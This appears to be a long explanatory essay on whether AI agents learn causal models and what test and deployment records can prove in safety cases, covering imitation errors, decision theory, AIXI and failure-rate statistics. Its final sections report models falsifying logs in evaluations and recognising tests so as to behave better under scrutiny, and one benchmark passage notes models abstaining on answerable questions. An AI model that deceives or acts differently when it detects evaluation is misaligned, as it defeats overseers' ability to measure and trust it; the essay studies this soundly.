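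An observer who knows neither an agent's beliefs nor its goals has more possibilities to consider. Suppose that an agent never restarts servers with failing disks. It may believe that a restart would destroy data, or it may have learned to avoid anything that brings an engineer to the site. If the company starts keeping a second copy of every disk, the first kind of agent might begin restarting these servers, while the second would still leave them alone, even though the two could have behaved identically until then.

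### What a system that copes with every shift must know

These results start from behaviour in a few domains and leave much about the world model open. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if a system does well under every shift in a very large range, its policies across those shifts determine a causal model of its environment.

"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" considers a system that knows which shift has occurred in its environment but can't retrain. Each shift is an intervention that changes a variable's value by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or reversing it, or a random mixture of these interventions. If the system always chooses the best policy under these shifts, then for almost all tasks its policies determine the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the policies have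 a small amount of *regret*, the amount by which their expected utility falls short of the best policy's, they determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

A system's choices can reveal causes. Suppose a system has to guess whether a server will fail tonight, and it gets one point if it is right. When engineers hold the room at a high temperature, the server fails with a probability p that the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the system that with probability q the engineers will instead make sure the server keeps running. The chance of failure is then (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes from "fail" to "keep running" when this drops below one half. If the system switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Repeating the procedure at a low temperature would show how much temperature affects failure.

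In this example, the observer sees only the system's guesses, never a server failure. Richens and Everitt recover the whole model by extending the method to every relevant variable. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition that, to control the utility under every disturbance, a system must know how the utility's direct causes affect it, what affects those causes, and so on back through the graph.

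"Almost all" excludes finely balanced environments. For example, a variable might affect how widely the utility varies but not its average, so changing the variable would never change the best decision. Richens and Everitt also tested the method in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and measured how its errors depended on regret.

Richens and Everitt's theorems cover only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that influences the utility. Labelling a fault as minor or severe qualifies, because the label doesn't change the fault. The theorems don't cover restarting a server, which is meant to affect whether the server recovers, or treating a patient or deleting a file. The researchers expected to be able to lift the restriction, which mainly simplified their proofs, but the theorems don't apply to most of what an agent does with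 software tools.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) address this gap in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proving that the conclusion also holds when an agent's actions change its environment. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes how other people drive by occupying a lane. These results still assume that the agent can cope with shifts in its environment, which is what an evaluator wants to establish.

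### Agents whose actions change the state

Richens and colleagues allow actions to affect the environment from the start, but they consider a different ability. Their agent has to achieve many different goals in one environment, and the way that environment works does not change.

The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's policy is deterministic, and for every goal up to depth n its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If δ is 0.1, the agent's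 chance of success is at least 90% of the best achievable.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's policy alone, Richens and colleagues can compute an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

We can estimate an action's success rate by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the action is restarting a server with full memory, which works 60% of the time. The agent can aim for at most r successes in 100 such restarts, or for more than r. When r is small, an agent that can accurately predict the success rate will aim for more than r. Once r passes about 60, it will switch to the other goal. The switching point therefore gives an estimate of the success rate, although a less reliable agent may switch too early or too late.

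If an action works 90% of the time and δ is 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 6 percentage points for n = 51 and 2 points for n = 501. This limit is much less informative for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, the error for n = 51 can be nearly seven in a thousand, so the agent need not have learned that the outcome is possible. A safety argument may depend on a rare outcome, such as a restart that wipes a disk.

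Richens and colleagues also trained agents on records of random actions in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to achieve deeper goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough in simple environments, though a low average error doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular action.

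Agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Their policy can be perfect without revealing anything definite about the probabilities, because they only have to pick the action most likely to work.

Many AI systems choose their actions partly at random, which the original theorem does not allow. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to random policies if δ is below one half, with a larger error bound. The limit makes sense because an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two goals, then pursue the chosen one as well as possible. It would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choice would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

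Knowing what each action does in one environment is not enough to predict what will happen if the environment changes. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state made up of two quantities, X and Y. An agent can plan perfectly with a model of how each action changes the pair, even if the model doesn't specify whether X affects Y or Y affects X. If someone then fixes X from outside, the agent may predict the wrong value of Y. The medical system had the same problem. It could predict the results of both treatments, but not what would happen when a drug fixed the patient's blood pressure.

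### An evaluator who has seen a few conditions

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes low regret under every shift in a very large set, but an evaluator who has seen a system succeed in five conditions knows only that it succeeds in those five. The evaluator therefore can't combine these results to conclude that a capable system must have an accurate causal model and so will behave predictably in new conditions. Both versions of the medical system would pass any number of tests on patients who don't take the second drug, but only one of them can be right about patients who do.

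The work on goal-directed agents does not offer an easy way around this either. An evaluator could build a model from an agent's answers about which goals it would choose, without letting it pursue them. But to trust that model, the evaluator has to know how often the agent fails at such goals, which would normally require watching it pursue many of them. Those observations would also show directly what many of the agent's actions lead to.

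If an evaluator knew a system's utility and had good reason to believe that the system handles a certain shift well, they could predict its choice by working out which option is best in the new environment. For example, an evaluator who knew that model A was true of the patients could calculate that treatment 1 is better with the second drug and expect a competent system to choose it. This requires a causal model of the patients, which the system's record can't supply if it contains no patients on the second drug.

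Current systems may also fit the assumptions poorly. Richens and colleagues stated in 2025 that most current systems don't satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so they assumed only that agents succeed at goals. Bellot and colleagues do assume that the system maximises expected utility. They accept that some systems may not be consistent enough for this, and that it doesn't describe a system trained never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility. Their structural causal models also exclude feedback loops, which are common when an agent acts repeatedly on the same servers.

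Some evidence suggests that neural networks form world models. Richens and Everitt discuss experiments by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had formed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the range of its training. Because the researchers intervened on the network itself, the experiments provide evidence that a record of its moves could not. But Othello has simple, fixed rules, and a network that represents the board correctly could still mispredict what a restart does to a failing disk.

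An evaluator could also ask a language model what it would do in the new conditions. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because it isn't obvious that a system's answers match its behaviour. The evaluator could compare answers with behaviour in conditions that can be tested, but would then have to assume that any match also holds in conditions that can't. That assumption is especially risky if the system can tell a test from real use.

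## Can a system trained on observations predict the results of its own actions?

An agent that decides whether to restart a server needs to estimate whether a restart will help. Many agents run on language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word of text that other people wrote. A model can learn from such records to predict what an expert will do and what will happen afterwards. But these predictions can fail once the model acts in the expert's place, even if it has learned the records perfectly.

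### Mistaking one's own choice for an expert's

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses two boxes to explain the problem. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from a record of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the record doesn't show how the expert knew.

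The model predicts well while the expert is choosing, because when the expert opens box 1, the model can infer that the prize is there.

Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it copies the expert's frequencies and picks each box half the time. Suppose it picks box 1 and then updates as if the expert had done so:

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

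The model would have been just as certain of a prize if it had picked box 2, yet it will find a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, but only the expert's choice was evidence, because the expert knew the location.

The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention. The model picks box 1 with probability 0.5 wherever the prize is, so the choice carries no information:

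P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

A model that learned from the first server company's log could make the same mistake. If it restarts a server without data on how severe the fault is, and then treats its own restart as evidence that the fault was probably minor, it will predict a 78% chance of recovery when the true chance is 60%.

The correction depends on knowing what causes what. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player opened, the model would be correct to predict a prize every time. No correction is needed, either, if the model's input includes everything the expert's choice depended on. For example, if the input includes the prize's location, anyone's choice of box adds no information about where the prize is.

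### The bandit demonstration

Ortega and colleagues also tried both calculations on a standard multi-armed bandit problem, a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A simulated expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model is given these probabilities but not which arm is best, and it has to imitate the expert for twenty rounds.

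Suppose the model pulls arm 3 in the first round and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best rather than any one other arm by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Winning nothing multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. The odds therefore double, and the probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% despite the loss. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, it updates only on the result, and the probability falls to about 8%.

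Each calculation had three runs. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, one run pulled the same bad arm in 19 of 20 rounds, another pulled a different bad arm in 14, and the third settled on the best arm. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, every run tried several arms, and 14 of the 15 pulls in the last five rounds were of the best one. Six short runs are only an illustration, but in a run of any length, treating pulls as evidence means that every pull at least doubles the odds in favour of the arm pulled, whether or not it yields a reward.

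A chatbot has a similar problem. The user's words are evidence about what the user knows or wants, while the chatbot's earlier words are not, but a standard language model processes both in the same way. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it is tacos, and says it is cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. They expect the error to be small when the conversation contains enough information about what the model can't observe.

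Ortega and colleagues' remedy needs an expert present during training. The model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and training moves the model towards the expert's answer. The episode then continues from the model's own action. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the model opens a different box from the one opened in a recording, that recording doesn't show what happens next. Another recording may begin with the model's box but come from a game with the prize somewhere else. They point out that recordings couldn't replace the expert even if they contained every possible sequence of events. They left open the problem of learning from recordings alone.

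### Causal confusion

In the box example, the model has less information than the expert had. An imitator can also fail because it has information that the expert ignored.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a neural network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is a very good predictor of braking in the recordings, so the network can learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, it then fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off.

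To test this, researchers gave networks trained to imitate an expert an extra input, the previous action, in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, a small number on the screen showed the action. Networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra input was better at predicting the expert's moves on recordings it hadn't trained on, but scored lower when it played.

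They found the same pattern in driving results by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks in a realistic video game with and without a history of the car's past positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

An evaluator who judged the two networks by how well they predicted recordings would have chosen the network that drove worse. Copying past actions is a plausible reason the history made driving worse, but these figures don't prove it.

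To find out which inputs mattered, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the environment and compared the rewards. In the two control tasks, a few dozen attempts were enough to identify the inputs the expert had used. They tested this only in fairly simple simulations.

Later work found the same problem in other settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies copying the previous action as its most frequent form. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports that standard imitation methods all failed when such a misleading input was present, while a method that planned ahead when making each decision was much more robust. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the same confusion occurred in three robot tasks when systems learned their goals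 from people's preferences, even with many comparisons.

### What a passive learner can pick up from other people's experiments

Text contains the results of experiments as well as observations. Suppose the first server company tosses a coin for a month to decide which servers to restart, and an engineer publishes the results. A model trained on them can learn that restarts make no difference, although it has never restarted a server.

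Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that training on a fixed record can teach more than correlations. They distinguish *passive* data, which the learner had no part in producing, from *observational* data, in which nobody intervened. For example, a scientific paper about an experiment is passive data for its reader, but it still reports the results of interventions.

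One study tried the idea in a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed from one episode to the next. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The agent learned only by imitating recordings of this expert. D never affected E in the recordings, directly or indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test, and the agent had to discover this by experimenting.

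The agent earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than those of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. In a version with ten variables, the agent learned to experiment on only the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen that combination of variables in training.

This is consistent with the conclusion of Ortega and colleagues that demonstrations alone are not enough in general, because the experts in the two cases start with different knowledge. The expert in the five-variable world learns how the variables are connected through experiments that appear in the recording, so the imitator sees everything that the later choices depend on. When an expert already knows where the prize is, the imitator can copy only the choice.

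Explanations can supply some of the missing information. In another experiment, agents learned from recordings in which the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so they couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also had to predict explanations about shape during training chose the object with the unique shape when, later, no single object was unique in all three features.

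Lampinen and colleagues gave a text version of a related task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. The model had to experiment to learn which of three features earned a reward. Four worked examples covered two of the features, and the test used the third. The model generalised to the third feature only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had also picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with good help rather than what it would usually do.

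In the tasks that required experiments, the system could intervene during the test, and the researchers found that observation alone was not enough in the five-variable world. An agent that has learned how to experiment still doesn't know whether restarts help at a new company until it tries some or reads about someone else's trial.

### Do current models know when an effect can't be identified?

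An agent that can't experiment should at least recognise when a question can't be answered from its data. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this among other skills. Each task includes an invented story, and most also include data from a hidden structural causal model, which the agent can analyse by writing and running code. When the effect isn't identifiable, the correct answer is to abstain.

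In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and the researcher wants to know how much irrigation erodes the soil. How easily water passes through the soil affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but nobody has recorded it. The subsidy is an instrument, like the rota that assigned operators to faults. Without further assumptions, it only narrows the bounds on irrigation's effect, so the agent should decline to give a single figure.

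Leban and colleagues ran twelve models three times each on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a harder one of 200. Every model could work out from the stories which variables influenced which, almost without error. The models differed much more in judging whether an effect was identifiable. The table gives results for eight of them, as percentages of the tasks where the model should have abstained or did abstain:

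| | Answered when it should have abstained (realistic exam) | The same (hard exam) | Abstained when it should have answered (realistic exam) | The same (hard exam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 11% | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 48% | 2% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 31% | 0% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48% | 9% | 4% | 8% |
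| GLM 5.3 | 54% | 22% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 65% | 45% | 6% | 20% |

Only 16 tasks in the realistic exam called for abstention, so each accounts for about six percentage points of the abstention score. Even so, most models gave an answer in a large share of the cases where none was justified. Instruments also often misled the models. On realistic tasks built around an instrument, models correctly answered between 31% and 95% of yes-or-no and similar questions, with GPT-6 Astra scoring highest.

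The opposite error was common in what Pearl calls front-door graphs. There, a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, but the action works entirely through a recorded intermediate step that the hidden factor doesn't directly affect. This makes the effect identifiable. On the hard exam, models answered an average of 41% of these questions correctly, and many refused to answer because they had noticed the hidden factor. GPT-6 Astra answered 87% correctly, and Gemma answered 4% correctly.

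The models were also overconfident about effects they could estimate. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the interval was in the right place but too narrow. GPT-6 Astra ranked only fourth overall on the hard exam because of its intervals.

GPT-6 Astra's results show that a current model can apply causal assumptions very reliably when it is given them, as it is in the CausalDS stories, which describe what influences what. When Palcuie found that language models confuse correlation with causation in real server failures, nobody had given them a causal graph. A high score on CausalDS therefore doesn't show that an agent can find out which graph is true of a company's servers, or that it will apply identification methods when it chooses its own actions.

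### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about cases where a choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause, but the imitator's choice of box is no evidence about the prize.

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. A player sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take either the closed box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor put the million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The predictor is right about 99% of the players who take only the closed box and 99% of those who take both. The player knows all this.

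**Evidential decision theory** recommends the act with the best expected result, given that one performs it:

Closed box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

The best argument for taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem is that people who do so get rich. An observer betting on each player's winnings would use the same evidence.

**Causal decision theory** replaces P(million | act) with P(million | do(act)). The money is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing that the player does now can change that. If p is the probability that the million is there, then:

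Closed box only: 1,000,000 × p

Both boxes: 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is. A friend who could see into the closed box would always advise the player to take both. A causal decision theorist can accept that people who take one box usually end up richer, but reply that the predictor offered them more money to begin with.

The player's way of deciding is a confounder because it influences both the choice and the prediction, which determines the contents of the box. Severity is likewise a confounder in the server log, and few people would restart a server merely because restarts are a sign of minor faults. This seems to favour causal decision theory.

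In a similar objection to evidential decision theory, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. The theory appears to imply that people who enjoy smoking should give it up, although quitting wouldn't protect them. Its defenders reply that the gene works by making people want to smoke, so someone who notices the desire already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds nothing to it. This is the situation of the model that can see where the prize is. The reply is weaker if the gene influences choices in ways that people can't notice.

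**Functional decision theory**, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, selects the output of the player's decision procedure that would have the best results. If the predictor simulates the player, the same procedure produces both the prediction and the choice, so outputting "closed box only" gives an expected 990,000, compared with 11,000 for taking both boxes. But if the predictor relied on some correlated trait, such as a gene, the output wouldn't affect the prediction, and the best choice under the theory would be to take both boxes. The theory also permits smoking when it is harmless.

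The main attraction of functional decision theory is that people who follow it win the million without having to avoid harmless acts that happen to be bad news. Even a causal decision theorist who heard about the game before the prediction would want to become someone who takes one box. Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box at the time of choosing. But applying the theory requires working out what would follow if a fixed procedure had a different output from its actual one, and there is no generally accepted way to do this. It's also unclear how similar two procedures must be to count as the same.

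Much of this disagreement disappears when the task is to predict results. Suppose a developer builds an agent to play the game, and the predictor examines the agent before it plays. The developer can expect $990,000 from an agent that takes one box and $11,000 from one that takes both. All three theories agree because here the developer's decision causes the prediction. If the developer secretly replaces the agent after the prediction, the contents of the box are already fixed, and an agent that takes both boxes will collect $1,000 more than one that takes only one.

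The earlier formula for the effect of a policy would give the wrong answer here. It assumes that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it, but the closed box contains a million only if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. A similar problem could arise whenever people or other programs examine an agent and adjust to what they expect it to do.

### AIXI and agents that predict themselves

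AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Nobody could run it exactly, because it considers every environment in a class that includes all computable ones. AIXI gives more weight to simpler environments, updates the weights as it receives observations and rewards, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

AIXI treats its actions as inputs. Each hypothesis predicts what AIXI will observe if it takes certain actions, but doesn't predict the actions. AIXI's choices are therefore never evidence about which hypothesis is true. Ortega and colleagues say an agent should treat its own actions this way. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons from outside and doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. A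 real AI system runs on a computer inside its environment, where others can copy it, predict it or change it.

The most direct alternative is joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and observations as one sequence. A hypothesis that predicted the agent's action well gains weight, and this changes what the agent expects next. Wyeth and Hutter describe the result as a kind of evidential decision theory.

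Joint AIXI and AIXI choose differently in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the open box holds 1,000, the closed box holds either 1,000,000 or nothing, and two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the closed box is full and the agent takes only that box with probability 0.99. Under the second, the closed box is empty and the agent takes only that box with probability 0.01. When joint AIXI considers taking only the closed box, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.99, so it expects 990,000. When it considers taking both, that weight falls to 0.01, so it expects 11,000. AIXI's hypotheses can specify only whether the box is full, so their weights stay equal whichever action it considers, and it expects 500,000 from one box and 501,000 from both.

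AIXI might still learn to take one box if the game were repeated. It would receive the million much more often after taking one box than after taking both, and it can represent that pattern as a rule that its actions determine its rewards. The rule would be causally wrong, because the predictor fills the box before AIXI chooses, but it would predict the rewards well as long as the predictor could anticipate AIXI's choices.

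Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and then observes the same digit. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will copy the action. Its hypotheses must predict the agent's actions as well as its observations, so a hypothesis that is right about the environment can lose weight because it is wrong about the agent. AIXI's hypotheses don't predict actions, so its weight on the copying rule never falls, whatever the agent does.

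No computer program could generate that sequence, and joint AIXI itself might never produce it, so the proof doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly in practice. A technical adjustment that makes the probabilities of the next symbol add up to one removes the failure. Joint AIXI then learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions it takes. Whether a similar result holds for environments with randomness is an open question.

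If an agent assumes from the start that its policy and its environment are independent, its choice of action gives it no evidence about the environment, and its predictions about the environment agree with AIXI's up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that is uncertain about its own policy, makes this assumption. So an agent that predicts its own actions will reason evidentially only if its hypotheses also connect the agent with its environment, as severity connects the operators' decisions with recovery.

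*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents whose hypotheses do connect their own policy to their environment. Such hypotheses matter most when the environment contains other agents that may decide in the same way. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two near-identical agents choose separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting if the other's choice is fixed, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its policy as independent of its environment can't take into account that its twin will probably choose as it does.

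In the same work, Wyeth and Hutter don't regard joint AIXI as a good solution. Joint AIXI is probably harder to compute than the hypotheses it considers, so possibly none of them correctly describes a world that contains it. They favour reflective AIXI, which avoids this problem by giving agents and environments access to the same oracle, a device that answers questions about what programs with access to it will output. This lets an agent reason about environments that contain agents as powerful as itself. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know how such an agent would treat the prospect of improving itself.

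## What can test and deployment records support in a safety argument?

Companies judge an AI agent mostly by records of how it or an earlier version behaved in testing and deployment. Anyone who uses such a record in a safety case has to explain why it justifies a claim about future behavior.

### From evidence to a claim

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a fire at its Windscale reactor. According to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, the regulator began setting goals and leaving operators to show how they had met them. Buhl and colleagues say a system should be presumed unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Habli and colleagues also report the criticism that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a way to regulate, and that industries adopt them largely because they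 seem sensible.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and presents a template that divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company claims that its agent will delete a production database in fewer than one in a thousand faults. Its evidence is that the agent handled 3,000 faults in tests and deleted nothing. The argument links this evidence to the claim by combining a statistical calculation with an assumption that the faults the agent handles at the company will resemble those in the tests.

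The template has seven categories of evidence. The last column of this table sorts them by the kind of fact they usually report:

| Category | Typical contents | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Tests, attempts to provoke failures, user studies | What happened, or what changed if the testers varied one thing on purpose |
| Comparative | Benchmark results against people or other systems | What happened |
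| Operational | Logs, monitoring reports, audit trails | What happened |
| Model-based | Simulations, calculated probabilities of harm | How the system works, if the model's assumptions are right |
| Expert-derived | Structured judgements, scenario exercises, forecasts | Whatever the experts relied on |
| Formal | Mathematical proofs about the software | How the system works, if the proof matches the software in use |
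| Mechanistic | Studies of a network's internal workings | How the system works, and what changed if researchers altered it |

If testers run an agent on a thousand faults and count the failures, they get a record, though one from conditions they chose. The test is an experiment, in the sense used so far, only if they also change something and compare the results to learn what makes a difference. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes such a comparison. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, its rate of deception rose from 3.4% to 21% when the testers gave it a more strongly worded goal.

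Lee and colleagues found that safety cases for AI mostly make conditional claims and support them with empirical evidence. In their example, a new model does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two earlier versions that people have used safely for more than a year, so the developer infers that the new model is safe too. This inference holds only if the benchmarks track whatever made the earlier versions safe and a year of use is long enough to reveal the failures that matter. Many of the studies made such comparisons without establishing how safe the older system was.

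### What a run of successes proves

Suppose that the agent has the same probability p of deleting a database in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a deletion is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

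p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 faults without a deletion, the limit is one in a thousand, as the company claimed. For a limit of one in a million, the company would need 2,995,731 trials without a failure. If one trial failed, the limit would rise to about 4.7/n, and the company would need about 4.7 million trials in all.

The rule is attractive because it requires no knowledge of how the agent works, but it does require independent trials. Testers often run a language model many times on the same scenario because its outputs vary. If they ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent always behaved the same way within a scenario, they would have only 30 independent trials. Under the rule, the upper limit on the share of scenarios that cause a failure would then be about 10%.

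The 95% also applies only to a single test run planned in advance. Suppose a developer keeps revising an agent until one version passes all 3,000 trials, but none of the revisions helps, so every version still fails an average of once in a thousand trials. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty versions passes. A reader who sees only the last run would take it as much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

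Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered software that must fail less than once in a billion hours, a common target for critical aircraft systems. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. They also asked what someone with no other information should expect after t hours without a failure. If all failure rates λ seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance of another t hours without a failure is

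∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

The first factor is the probability density of the failure rate λ given the record, and the second is the probability of running another t hours without failure at that rate. After a year without failure, the probability of a second such year is therefore one half.

Engineers usually have other information, such as experience with similar products or knowledge of how a team works. Littlewood and Strigini examined several such sources and concluded that combining them helps, but not enough to establish rates this low for complex software.

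Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths. At the American rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

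Software agents are easier to test at scale than cars because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, so a million test tasks is realistic. But supporting Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one catastrophe in ten million years by this method would still take 30 million failure-free years. Running more copies doesn't obviously provide those years, since a catastrophe may depend on what all the copies and their users do together.

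### Where the cases come from

All these calculations assume that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones, with each kind of case equally common in both. Suppose an agent never deletes a database in ordinary conditions, but does so in 10% of cases where its access token has expired. Expired tokens occur in one in 10,000 test cases and one in 20 cases at the company:

Failure rate in tests: 0.0001 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

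Failure rate in use: 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 in 200

The agent has a 74% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a deletion. If it does, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its deletion rate at one in 10,000, but the real rate is fifty times that limit. Neither the agent nor its behaviour in any given situation has changed. As with the server log, the error comes from applying the weights of one population to another.

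An evaluator who knew that expired tokens mattered could correct for this by testing more of them. Lee and colleagues recognise that inductive evidence depends on how representative the tests are, and statistical evidence on assumptions of independence and stability. But a record of successes doesn't show which differences matter. Even an observer with unlimited data on an agent's past behaviour often can't determine what it will choose in new conditions.

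### When the system recognises a test

Tests often differ recognizably from real use, and a model that detects the difference may behave better in tests than it otherwise would. More tests of the same sort would then tighten the upper bound on its failure rate in tests but not in use.

Suppose a model detects 99% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at rate f when it does not detect a test. Its failure rate in tests is then 0.01 × f, so after n clean tests the upper bound on f is 300/n instead of 3/n. If the model detects every test, no number of clean tests can put an upper bound on f.

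Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured in 2026 how recognisable tests are. They gave complete records of the OpenAI model GPT-5.2's work to fresh copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's original written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, or was thinking about how others would grade or monitor it:

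| Source of the record | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoned that this was an alignment test | Reasoned about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The classifications seemed to rest largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The other columns are lower because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so while working. Those columns include only what the model writes, so they may miss cases where it recognizes a test without mentioning it.

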